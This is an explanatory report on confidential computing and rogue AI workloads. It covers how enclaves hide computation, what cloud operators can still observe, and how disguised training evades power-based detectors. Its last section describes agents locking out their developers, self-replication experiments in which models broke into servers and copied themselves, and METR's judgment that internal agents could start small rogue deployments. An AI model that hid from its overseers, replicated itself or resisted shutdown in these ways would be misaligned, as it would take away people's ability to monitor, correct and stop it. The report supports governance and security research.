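# Confidential computing and rogue AI: how the same hardware hides workloads and verifies them

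## How a computer can hide a computation and still report what it runs

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep a running program and its data secret from whoever owns the machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, follows the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in defining it as the protection of data in use inside a hardware environment that can give evidence of what it runs. Encryption has protected stored data and network traffic for decades, but it left data unprotected while it was being processed. A processor needs the actual numbers in order to multiply them, and on an ordinary server anyone with full control of the machine can copy those numbers out of memory. Confidential computing protects data during processing too. The chip can also sign a report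 of which program it started, and someone far away can check the signature.

Suppose a regulator asks a cloud company whether a customer is running a forbidden AI model on a rented server with eight AI chips. On an ordinary server, the company's staff could check, because the software that divides a machine among customers can also read each customer's memory. If the server uses confidential computing, they would see only encrypted data. The chips do hold an exact fingerprint of the software they started, but using it to answer the regulator is harder than it looks and may not be possible.

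The cloud company in this case is the operator, which owns and runs the machines. The customer is the tenant, who rents them and chooses the software. A workload is any computing job on a machine. In AI the main workloads are training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the weights can run it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) considers this a reason AI is much harder to control than nuclear material, since anyone can copy a model or carry it across a border, and it gives off no radiation.

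A rogue workload is AI computation that nobody entitled to permit it has permitted. The term covers three rather different situations.

One kind of hidden computation is a forbidden run, which a person starts. A company that has agreed to serve only approved models might run a banned one on some of its own chips, or a tenant might rent servers for a purpose the law prohibits. Gloria Z points out that on a machine already running one compliant, fully attested job, the operator's software can easily start another protected job with a different model and no monitoring, and neither job can observe the other.

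The hidden computation could also be a stolen model, a copy of somebody's weights running where the owner never put it. The hardware can hide the copy, but it can also prevent the theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research institute RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

An AI could also act on its own, obtaining computing power and keeping itself or a copy running without any person deciding that it should. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI combine, names "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a possible danger and adds that researchers still have to work out which threats of this sort are realistic.

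The operator may be responsible for a forbidden run, in which case an outsider needs evidence that the operator cannot fake. An operator hosting a stolen model or a self-directed AI more likely doesn't know it, and would willingly inspect the workload if the hardware allowed it.

### Keeping the operator out

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a separate computer. The hypervisor manages their memory and can therefore read it. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from the hypervisor and everything else the operator controls.

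The processor seals off a program through memory isolation and memory encryption. With isolation, it blocks other software from certain regions of memory. With encryption, it encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key that the hardware generates and keeps in registers that no software can read, however privileged. The hypervisor still allocates memory, disk space and devices, but everything it handles is ciphertext. Gloria Z notes that it can still track which addresses the program accesses and when. The hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters inside the enclave, because each would let an administrator follow the computation from outside. Software alone could not provide this protection because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, one piece of privileged software can always disable a barrier that another has set up.

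Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX held a single application, which developers had to write specially for the enclave. The newer form, the confidential virtual machine, holds a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. A tenant can move almost any existing program into one, which made the technology practical for AI.

Homomorphic encryption is an alternative that computes on data without decrypting it. Users don't have to trust a chip maker, but it is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private AI services, reports that one homomorphic encryption system runs at about 0.2 tokens (pieces of words) per second.

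### Measurement and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer derives from a file. The smallest change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes what it loads: the firmware, then the operating system, then whatever comes next. It folds each hash into a register by the rule

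new value = H(old value, H(next component)),

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and on their order, and software that loads late cannot erase the trace of software that loaded early. This value is the measurement.

Anyone could make up a measurement, since it is only a number, so the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. NVIDIA says it fuses a signing key into each graphics processor (GPU) during manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host system. The maker publishes certificates that link such keys to its own root key. A measurement signed with a certified key is an attestation, and the person or organization that checks it is the verifier.

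Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to an AI model in somebody else's data centre. Neither the hospital nor the company that owns the model trusts the operator. Designs differ in detail, but a session runs roughly like this:

1. The operator's hypervisor launches a confidential virtual machine from a disk image that the model owner has supplied. The image holds an operating system and inference software. It holds no secrets, and the weights lie next to it in encrypted form.
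2. The processor hashes each component as it loads and stores the measurement.
3. The software inside the enclave generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The model owner's key server, acting as verifier, sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the nonce and the enclave's public key. The GPU signs a report of its own.
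6. The key server follows the certificates up to the chip makers' root keys. It checks that the nonce is its own, that the firmware has no known holes, and that the measurement equals the value the model owner expects.
7. Only now does the key server send the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it.
8. The hospital's software makes the same checks, then encrypts the notes for the enclave and sends them.

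The nonce stops an operator from replaying a report recorded before the operator tampered with the machine. According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, auditors found that Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp at first lacked this protection, and Meta has since fixed the problem. The public key in the report stops the operator from forwarding a genuine report from one that hasn't been tampered with while sending the hospital's data to another machine. NVIDIA says the handshake typically happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests.

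This exchange depends on the chip, its firmware and the chip maker keeping its root keys secure. Together with the measured software, these form the trusted computing base. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken that base with cheap equipment.

### From the processor to the GPU

AI models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. An enclave that covered only the central processor would have to send prompts and weights to the GPU unencrypted. To prevent this, NVIDIA built a confidential mode into the GPU itself. The GPU boots into a protected state, agrees on session keys with the confidential virtual machine, and then accepts only encrypted traffic. Because the GPU cannot access the enclave's memory, the driver encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared buffer outside the enclave. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Commands are encrypted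 too. The GPU also disables its profiling tools and fine-grained timers, which might otherwise leak what it computes.

Large models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast link called NVLink. There has been some confusion about whether confidential computing covers that link. In June 2026, Gloria Z still listed the size of frontier models as a difficulty, because they are too large for a single enclave. The concern is fair for NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). NVIDIA offers a mode that puts eight of these GPUs and four switches into one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between the GPUs stays unencrypted, according to its release notes.

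The concern is out of date for the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA now documents protected groups of up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted NVLink, and its *Supported Platforms* lists both servers for multi-GPU use. NVLink encryption arrived after the chips, which probably explains the older claims. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not get it to work learned that it would come in a later release. The user afterwards confirmed that eight B200s were running with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

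Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200 GPU, so eight hold about 1.46 terabytes. The Next Web (2026) reports that Apple's rebuilt Siri runs on a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size takes 1.2 terabytes and would fit on the eight GPUs.

Confidential computing works less well across many servers than within one. Big clusters rely on direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks these transfers, so data must go through the central processors instead. They did not measure how this affects performance. A frontier training run on thousands of GPUs would be poorly suited to today's enclaves.

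NVIDIA wants to extend the boundary to a whole rack, and says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, with 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, has confidential computing across the full rack. In October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the cloud company CoreWeave offers the hardware. It is less clear whether the protected mode is available across the rack. In June, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), still described attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system as a challenge. *Supported Platforms* does not list the rack either, so eight GPUs is the safer figure for late 2026.

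### What secrecy costs in speed

NVIDIA advertises that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal speed. Its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Outside measurements broadly agree, with a large caveat about software.

| Measured by | Hardware | Job | Slowdown |
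|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Inference, tuned software | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, stock software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference | 15–17.5% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a firm that is independent of NVIDIA but presumably has an interest in the result. Their comparison is careful, because they used the same machine, disks and GPUs and switched only the confidential mode on or off. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. Every command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In one test the serving software issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds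 to a 4.5-millisecond step. In a synthetic test, bundling a step's commands into a single one cut the slowdown to 4%.

Encryption on NVLink is harder to avoid. It takes 10–18% of the bandwidth between GPUs, which slows training because training uses that link constantly. One training run in a low-precision number format took 24% longer. Very short answers to prompts also have an overhead of about 14%.

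Confidential mode slows the older hardware more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two smaller models for Mozilla on a rented Google server. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15% and 17.5%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 that the penalty shrinks as inputs and batches grow, which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's explanation.

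Confidential computing no longer slows work enough to deter anyone, whatever their purpose. A tenant who wanted to hide a training run within one server would lose about a tenth of its speed.

### Who uses it

The best-known deployment is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which dates from 2024 and handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. At first it ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. *OpenPcc* objects that the party running the service also vouched for the hardware. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that software components which could leak user data now depend on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, which partly answers the objection. Apple's devices trust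 only software that Apple has approved. The launch did not include every protection, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple planned to add the full set gradually during beta testing.

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, on its own AI chips. In September 2026, the service gained a persistent memory that protects a user's data across devices (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Meta uses enclaves in WhatsApp so that its AI can process messages that Meta cannot read.

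On 16 September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service for business customers at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, quotes the company as saying that every inference returns an attestation report, but finds it unclear whether verification happens on each request or once at startup. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out confidential machines on which customers can build what they like.

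### Secrecy without attestation

Allen and colleagues distinguish the confidentiality of a trusted computer from its integrity, meaning assurance that the stated program produced the output. A blockchain, for instance, offers integrity even though everyone can read everything on it. The two features are easy to confuse in all these services because the company wants its customers to check the attestation.

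An enclave can hide a computation and report what it runs, but only the hiding is automatic. The processor encrypts the memory of any program the tenant loads, approved or not. The attestation report is useful only if the tenant's software requests it and passes it to a verifier who knows what the measured program does.

Gloria Z gives the example of someone who hosts a personal AI assistant in an Amazon enclave and verifies that exactly the right software is running. The attestation is genuine and the hash matches, but the assistant is written to send every prompt to Anthropic's servers, outside the enclave, for processing. To learn this from the hash, the user would need the source code and a reproducible build, which is a way of compiling the code that gives everyone the identical program and hence the same hash. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* found that neither Apple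 nor Meta fully provided a reproducible build.

A measurement taken at launch covers only what the machine loaded at launch. Common inference software loads whatever weights it receives, so its hash is the same for a harmless model and a banned one. The measurement can distinguish them only if the measured configuration also specifies the hash of the weights and the software refuses to load any others.

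The cloud company might therefore obtain a valid attestation from its tenant and still not know what the tenant is running. A hash that matches no known program doesn't identify the workload. The hash of a popular inference engine shows that the tenant is probably running a model, but not which one. The regulator gets an answer only if the hash matches a program whose code someone has read, and that program accepts only weights on an approved list.

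## What a cloud operator can still observe about an encrypted workload

A cloud company that cannot read a tenant's memory can still estimate how much computing the tenant does from its billing records, electricity use and network traffic. It normally also has a name for the account. It cannot find out which model is running or for what purpose. The significance of that loss depends on what the company could inspect before and what it had promised not to inspect.

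### What operators could inspect before encryption

Without encryption, the operator's hypervisor can read a tenant's code, weights and conversations, but contracts restrict this access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud companies could help governments regulate AI. Drawing on privacy policies and interviews with six providers, it reports that providers access customer data without permission only when they need to keep the machines working or the law compels them. Providers also typically audit which of their staff opened customer data, when, and with what authority.

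A customer can also rent a whole server as "bare metal", without the hypervisor, and supply all the software. The operator still controls the network but runs none of its own programs underneath the customer's.

So encryption mainly takes away access in exceptional cases, such as when staff have a court order or good reason to think a server is running a stolen model. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage, since no government can force a provider to hand over data it cannot read, and foreign customers may trust the provider more as a result. For anyone investigating a rogue workload, it is a loss, because access matters most when there are already grounds for suspicion.

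### The signals that remain

| Signal | On an encrypted machine | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Hidden | Only what the tenant chooses to prove by attestation |
| Weights | Hidden | As above |
| Prompts and outputs | Hidden | Nothing |
| Identity and payment | Visible | Who answers for the account, if the details are genuine |
| Chip-hours | Visible | The most computation the tenant can have done |
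| Power draw | Visible | Whether the chips are busy, and often whether they are training a model |
| Network volume and timing | Visible | Which servers work together, and how much data enters and leaves |
| Memory allocated | Visible | The largest model that would fit |

Heim and colleagues judge billing records very hard or impossible for a tenant to alter, because the operator assigns the hardware and counts the hours. A tenant can reshape its power draw and traffic, but doing so would probably slow its workload. Names, billing addresses and IP addresses are easier to fake.

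Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers, including securer, record keeper and verifier, and encryption affects each role differently. As securers, providers protect models against theft, which encryption makes easier. As record keepers, they retain data on who used how much hardware, and nearly all of this data remains available when the workload is encrypted. As verifiers, they check customers' claims. They can still confirm a customer's identity and the scale of a job, but they need the customer's cooperation to check which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

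The provider's last role is as an enforcer, and it can close an account without reading the workload. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, contrast this with exported chips, which nobody can switch off after the sale. To block one particular model wherever it runs, however, the provider would first have to recognise it.

### Estimating how much computing a tenant has done

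An AI chip has a peak speed, the most arithmetic operations it can perform per second, and real jobs achieve only a fraction of it, called utilisation. The estimate is then

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can make this conversion without accessing customer data.

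Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer who uses 60,000 NVIDIA H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

They give these figures as a rough estimate of what it takes to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. By this arithmetic, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

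The main uncertainty in the estimate is utilisation, which the operator has to guess or infer from power draw because confidential mode disables the GPU's profiling tools. The operator may also not know the number format, and peak speed is roughly twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The operator can instead assume 100% utilisation, which gives an upper limit of 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations for the same customer in 16-bit arithmetic.

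The upper limit on a server's computing speed lets a cloud operator rule out some workloads without decrypting anything. Suppose a regulator asks about a single rented server with eight B200 chips. Each chip peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the server peaks at 1.8 × 10¹⁶. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This server would need almost 18 years at full speed to reach that threshold, and still several years in the fastest low-precision formats. The operator can therefore tell the regulator that nobody has trained such a model on that server alone.

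The cloud operator can't tell the regulator how the tenant used the computing. The same number of chip-hours could go into one training run, several smaller ones, or months of answering prompts with a model trained elsewhere.

### Telling training from inference

When a large model is being trained, all the chips process a batch of data at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Because the chips do this in sync, the swing in total power grows in proportion to the number of chips, N. Inference servers work on unrelated requests, so their fluctuations partly cancel and the total fluctuation grows only as √N. Larger training runs therefore stand out more. With 10,000 chips, a synchronised swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, while independent fluctuations add up to only about 100 times that of one chip.

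Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that looks for this rhythm with a single power meter on the supply to a data centre. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link clogs, since every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the detector uses a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch changes. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, and searches for a strong frequency that shifts only gradually from one frame to the next. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of inference workloads. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

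These results come from simulated power readings. The model of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Their detector responds to any load with a rhythm similar to training's, including some lawful inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. It looks only for a dominant training run, and treats as normal the few small training jobs that are always running in the simulated data centre, which together use about a tenth of the AI power.

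Measurements closer to the chip can pick up smaller jobs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models, during training and inference, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. It recognised training mainly by the weight update, a brief and relatively quiet phase that inference lacks. The probe doesn't rely on the GPU's software, so it should work just as well on an encrypted machine, although the experiment did not include one.

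Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters from the GPU's own sensors once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those other workloads. This is the broadest of the three data sets, but it may be the least useful here, because NVIDIA's software reads the counters through the GPU's driver, which runs inside the tenant's enclave on a confidential machine. The operator would probably have to take readings elsewhere, such as at the power supply.

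A tenant can lower these detection rates by disguising training, but this generally takes more computing. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%, and a classifier trained on other disguises still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the detector's inner workings. After retraining, the detector caught 43–87% of such attempts when they used a trick that was not in its training data. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise left about one run in seven undetected after a day. In a test with a very small model, that disguise needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

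An honest operator is in a better position than these experiments suggest. Kimpson and colleagues considered an outside inspector facing a dishonest operator, who controls everything behind the meter and could smooth the load with batteries. A tenant controls neither the batteries nor the wiring, and the operator can meter the tenant's racks without having to account for the whole facility.

Network traffic is a second clue to what a workload is doing. Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their number, size, timing or destination. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to show heavy, patterned traffic among its own servers and very little with the internet, and an inference service to exchange data with outside users all day. The providers they interviewed said they often collect such traffic data already to tune their services.

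Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 encrypted servers and ten of them are secretly training a forbidden model. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari report, a single check would catch all ten but also flag about 300 innocent servers. Repeated checks would remove some of the false alarms, but would still flag customers who are legitimately training models.

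### Identity checks on cloud customers

Encryption does not affect what an operator knows about the person or company behind an account. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities under "know-your-customer" rules, and in October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed the same for providers of AI computing. US cloud companies then had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. The proposal covered only customers using more than a certain amount of computing. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tries to acquire more computing for itself, for instance to make copies, and argued that providers should make sure whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity.

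Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed the same month, told the Commerce Department to draft rules for identifying foreign cloud customers and reporting those who trained very large models. The department's proposed rule, published in January 2024, applied to all foreign customers of US providers, however little they rented. Heim and colleagues record complaints that it would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and American competitiveness. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still treats the order as a useful precedent and rates identity checks as feasible in the near term. It identifies coordination as the hard part, since a customer turned away by one provider can go to another.

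Providers already collect names, payment details and IP addresses for their own purposes. These records are enough to deter a careless offender, but somebody with a real name and a valid credit card can still run a stolen model. An AI acting alone would need a stolen account, a shell company or a person willing to rent servers for it. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were already advertising AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents. For the largest customers, they suggest the deeper investigations that banks carry out in risky cases, which can include tracing who ultimately owns a company. This is practical because few customers can afford to train a frontier model, but it would be much less practical for everyone who rents a server.

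The operator also has only the tenant's name on file, even if the tenant runs an AI service with a million users.

### Jobs split across accounts or providers

A customer who knows that providers report large jobs could break one up. Money launderers do the same when they divide a deposit into sums too small for the bank to report, a practice known as structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch it:

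1. For each job, the provider estimates the total operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between servers, and compares each with a threshold. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them as potential training.
2. For each customer, it adds up the suspect jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up suspect jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
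4. If a combined total or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a first-step threshold of 10²⁴. A customer would have to split a 10²⁶ job into more than a hundred pieces to get under it, and each piece would also have to stay below the speed and bandwidth limits. The procedure uses only data on rented hardware, time and traffic, so it would work equally well on encrypted machines.

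It is less certain whether providers would carry it out. Seferis and Fist argue for their design without testing it. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these competitors will share records about their customers with each other or with a regulator. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that would let providers discover they share a heavy user without exchanging customer lists. The scheme also depends heavily on identity checks, because it calculates totals separately for each customer and somebody with several convincing identities could defeat much of it.

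Seferis and Fist admit one technical case in which detection would fail. If the parts of a training run could train almost independently, there would be almost no traffic for a provider to use to connect them. Researchers have already cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. For a frontier model, even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and would recur at regular intervals, so Seferis and Fist expect providers to notice it.

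### Why a rogue model that answers prompts does not stand out

All these methods work best on very large jobs. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's power problems, describes training as thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for days to months. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that training left only about 3% of the power supply to spare, because the servers peak together, while inference left about 21%. Few customers rent enough hardware for a frontier training run, so an operator can investigate each of them.

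A rogue model that only answers prompts needs far less hardware, since even a trillion-parameter model fits on one eight-GPU server. The operator would see a paying customer using one server, with power draw that rises and falls with requests and network traffic at all hours. Thousands of lawful customers fit the same description. A classifier based on power draw would correctly label the job as inference, but this would not distinguish it from other jobs, because nearly every customer is running inference.

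Both stolen models and AIs pursuing their own ends can look like legitimate workloads. A stolen model performs the same arithmetic as a licensed copy, so its power draw should look the same. An AI pursuing its own ends might receive few prompts and contact many websites, but so does an ordinary software agent that a company has given a long task. Memory gives an upper limit on the model's size but doesn't show whose model it is.

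*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in EU, US and British policy and finds that all of them apply only to training, so none would draw attention to a server running inference. Identity checks are also harder to apply to inference, because it arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

A rogue deployment becomes easier to find as it grows. If it used thousands of GPUs under one account, its chip-hours alone would place it among the handful of customers the operator has reason to know well. If it ran on a single server, the operator would need a lead from elsewhere, such as a developer reporting a theft or a victim tracing an attack to the server's address. The operator could then close the account, but still could not confirm what had been running there.

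## What sealed hardware offers a rogue AI and what it denies it

An enclave can hide an AI program's memory and passwords from the company that hosts it, and even from the people who wrote it. But someone still has to pay for the server and keep it powered. Developers can use the same hardware against a rogue AI by making a model's weights decrypt only on machines they have approved.

### Programs that lock out their own developers

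In June 2024 a chatbot named Truth Terminal appeared on X. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe it as managing its own account and cryptocurrency wallet, and as the first such program to become a millionaire. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* objects that a person still copied out the chatbot's posts by hand. The chatbot's creator also held the same passwords, so followers could not tell who was in charge.

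Later that year the AI developer Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots, built an agent called tee_hee_he whose independence outsiders could check. Their code repository, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), dates from October. The developers started the program in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor and gave it an email account and an X account. The program replaced both passwords with ones it generated inside the enclave and removed every other way into the accounts. It also generated a private key for a cryptocurrency wallet, and the key never left the enclave.

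The processor then signed an attestation containing the software's hash and the X account's name. Anyone could compile the published code, compare its hash with the one in the attestation, and conclude that only this program could post. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on identity for autonomous agents, confirms that no developer could act as the agent during the run.

The agent posted every half hour and could send and receive cryptocurrency, but it depended on people for nearly everything else. The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the enclave, at a commercial service that the developers simply trusted. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that no current proof system is sufficient for agents that call a model this way. An attestation covers the program that sends the prompt, but the company running the model could still swap it or alter its replies. The developers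 also supplied the machine, and Nous Research admits that they could have shut it down at any time. After seven days the program revealed its passwords to them, as they had designed it to do.

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the enclave company Phala Network launched in 2024, went further. Its agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to pay their running costs. An agent whose token reaches a set market value can produce two offspring. People are still closely involved, because somebody has to buy the tokens. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that holders of a parent's token also vote on the character and purpose of its offspring.

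In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) cite Spore.fun as evidence that software can now outlive its owner and keep acting. They argue that such an agent can go bankrupt but never dies, because anybody who refills its wallet decades later can revive it. The wallet does survive, since thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain, but a large language model runs on particular servers, whose owners can turn them off. Hu and Fangting are more convincing when they argue that responsibility is spread among the model provider, the chip maker, the computing network and the token holders, so that nobody clearly answers for the agent.

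A developer can also seal the keys away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how the company Turnkey keeps signing keys in an enclave separate from the agent's software. The agent can request a payment, but the enclave signs it only if it meets the owner's rules, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients.

### What an AI would need to survive on its own

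METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term rogue replication for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and can avoid shutdown. In late 2025, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to be capable of this. It expected those agents to fail at least half the time on software tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. An AI that had to evade police and fraud investigators would need to be much more reliable than that, and agents usually do worse in messy real conditions than on tests.

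Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to independence into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do without people | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with software tools | Stop the program or cancel its accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut down its host |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Shut down copies faster than new ones start |
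| 4 | Change its own code and methods as conditions change | As at level 3, but against an agent that adapts |

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue must at least equal its costs for inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of one A100 GPU, which can run a model with 27 billion parameters, at $1 to $2 an hour. That is $168 to $336 a week, so the blogging agent's earnings would barely have covered the lowest rent. A model with 122 billion parameters needs two H100s, which cost $840 to $1,344 a week.

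In April 2026, Qu and colleagues considered a rogue agent's limited ability to earn money a serious obstacle. They pointed to the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the best agent had completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The index doesn't count the cost of running the agent, so this score doesn't show that an agent could make a profit. A rogue agent would also have to pay for a model that good, or steal it. But lack of skill is no longer a strong reason to expect such an agent to run out of money.

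Copying has become easier too. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told models to break into a server with one simple flaw and set up a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. Both installed an openly published model called Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. A small Qwen model copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, without human help after the first prompt.

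The test servers had no defences, and all had suitable GPUs, which few servers on the internet have. The models were also following instructions. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, although the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

At level 3, copies multiply only if new ones start faster than people remove old ones. In Air and colleagues' experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and the success rate on the third server in a chain was 6%. At that success rate and one attempt an hour, each running copy would produce another about every 17 hours. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. At these rates the copies would multiply, but only while they kept finding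 servers as vulnerable as those in the experiments. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck.

METR has also changed its view. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a February and March 2026 study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

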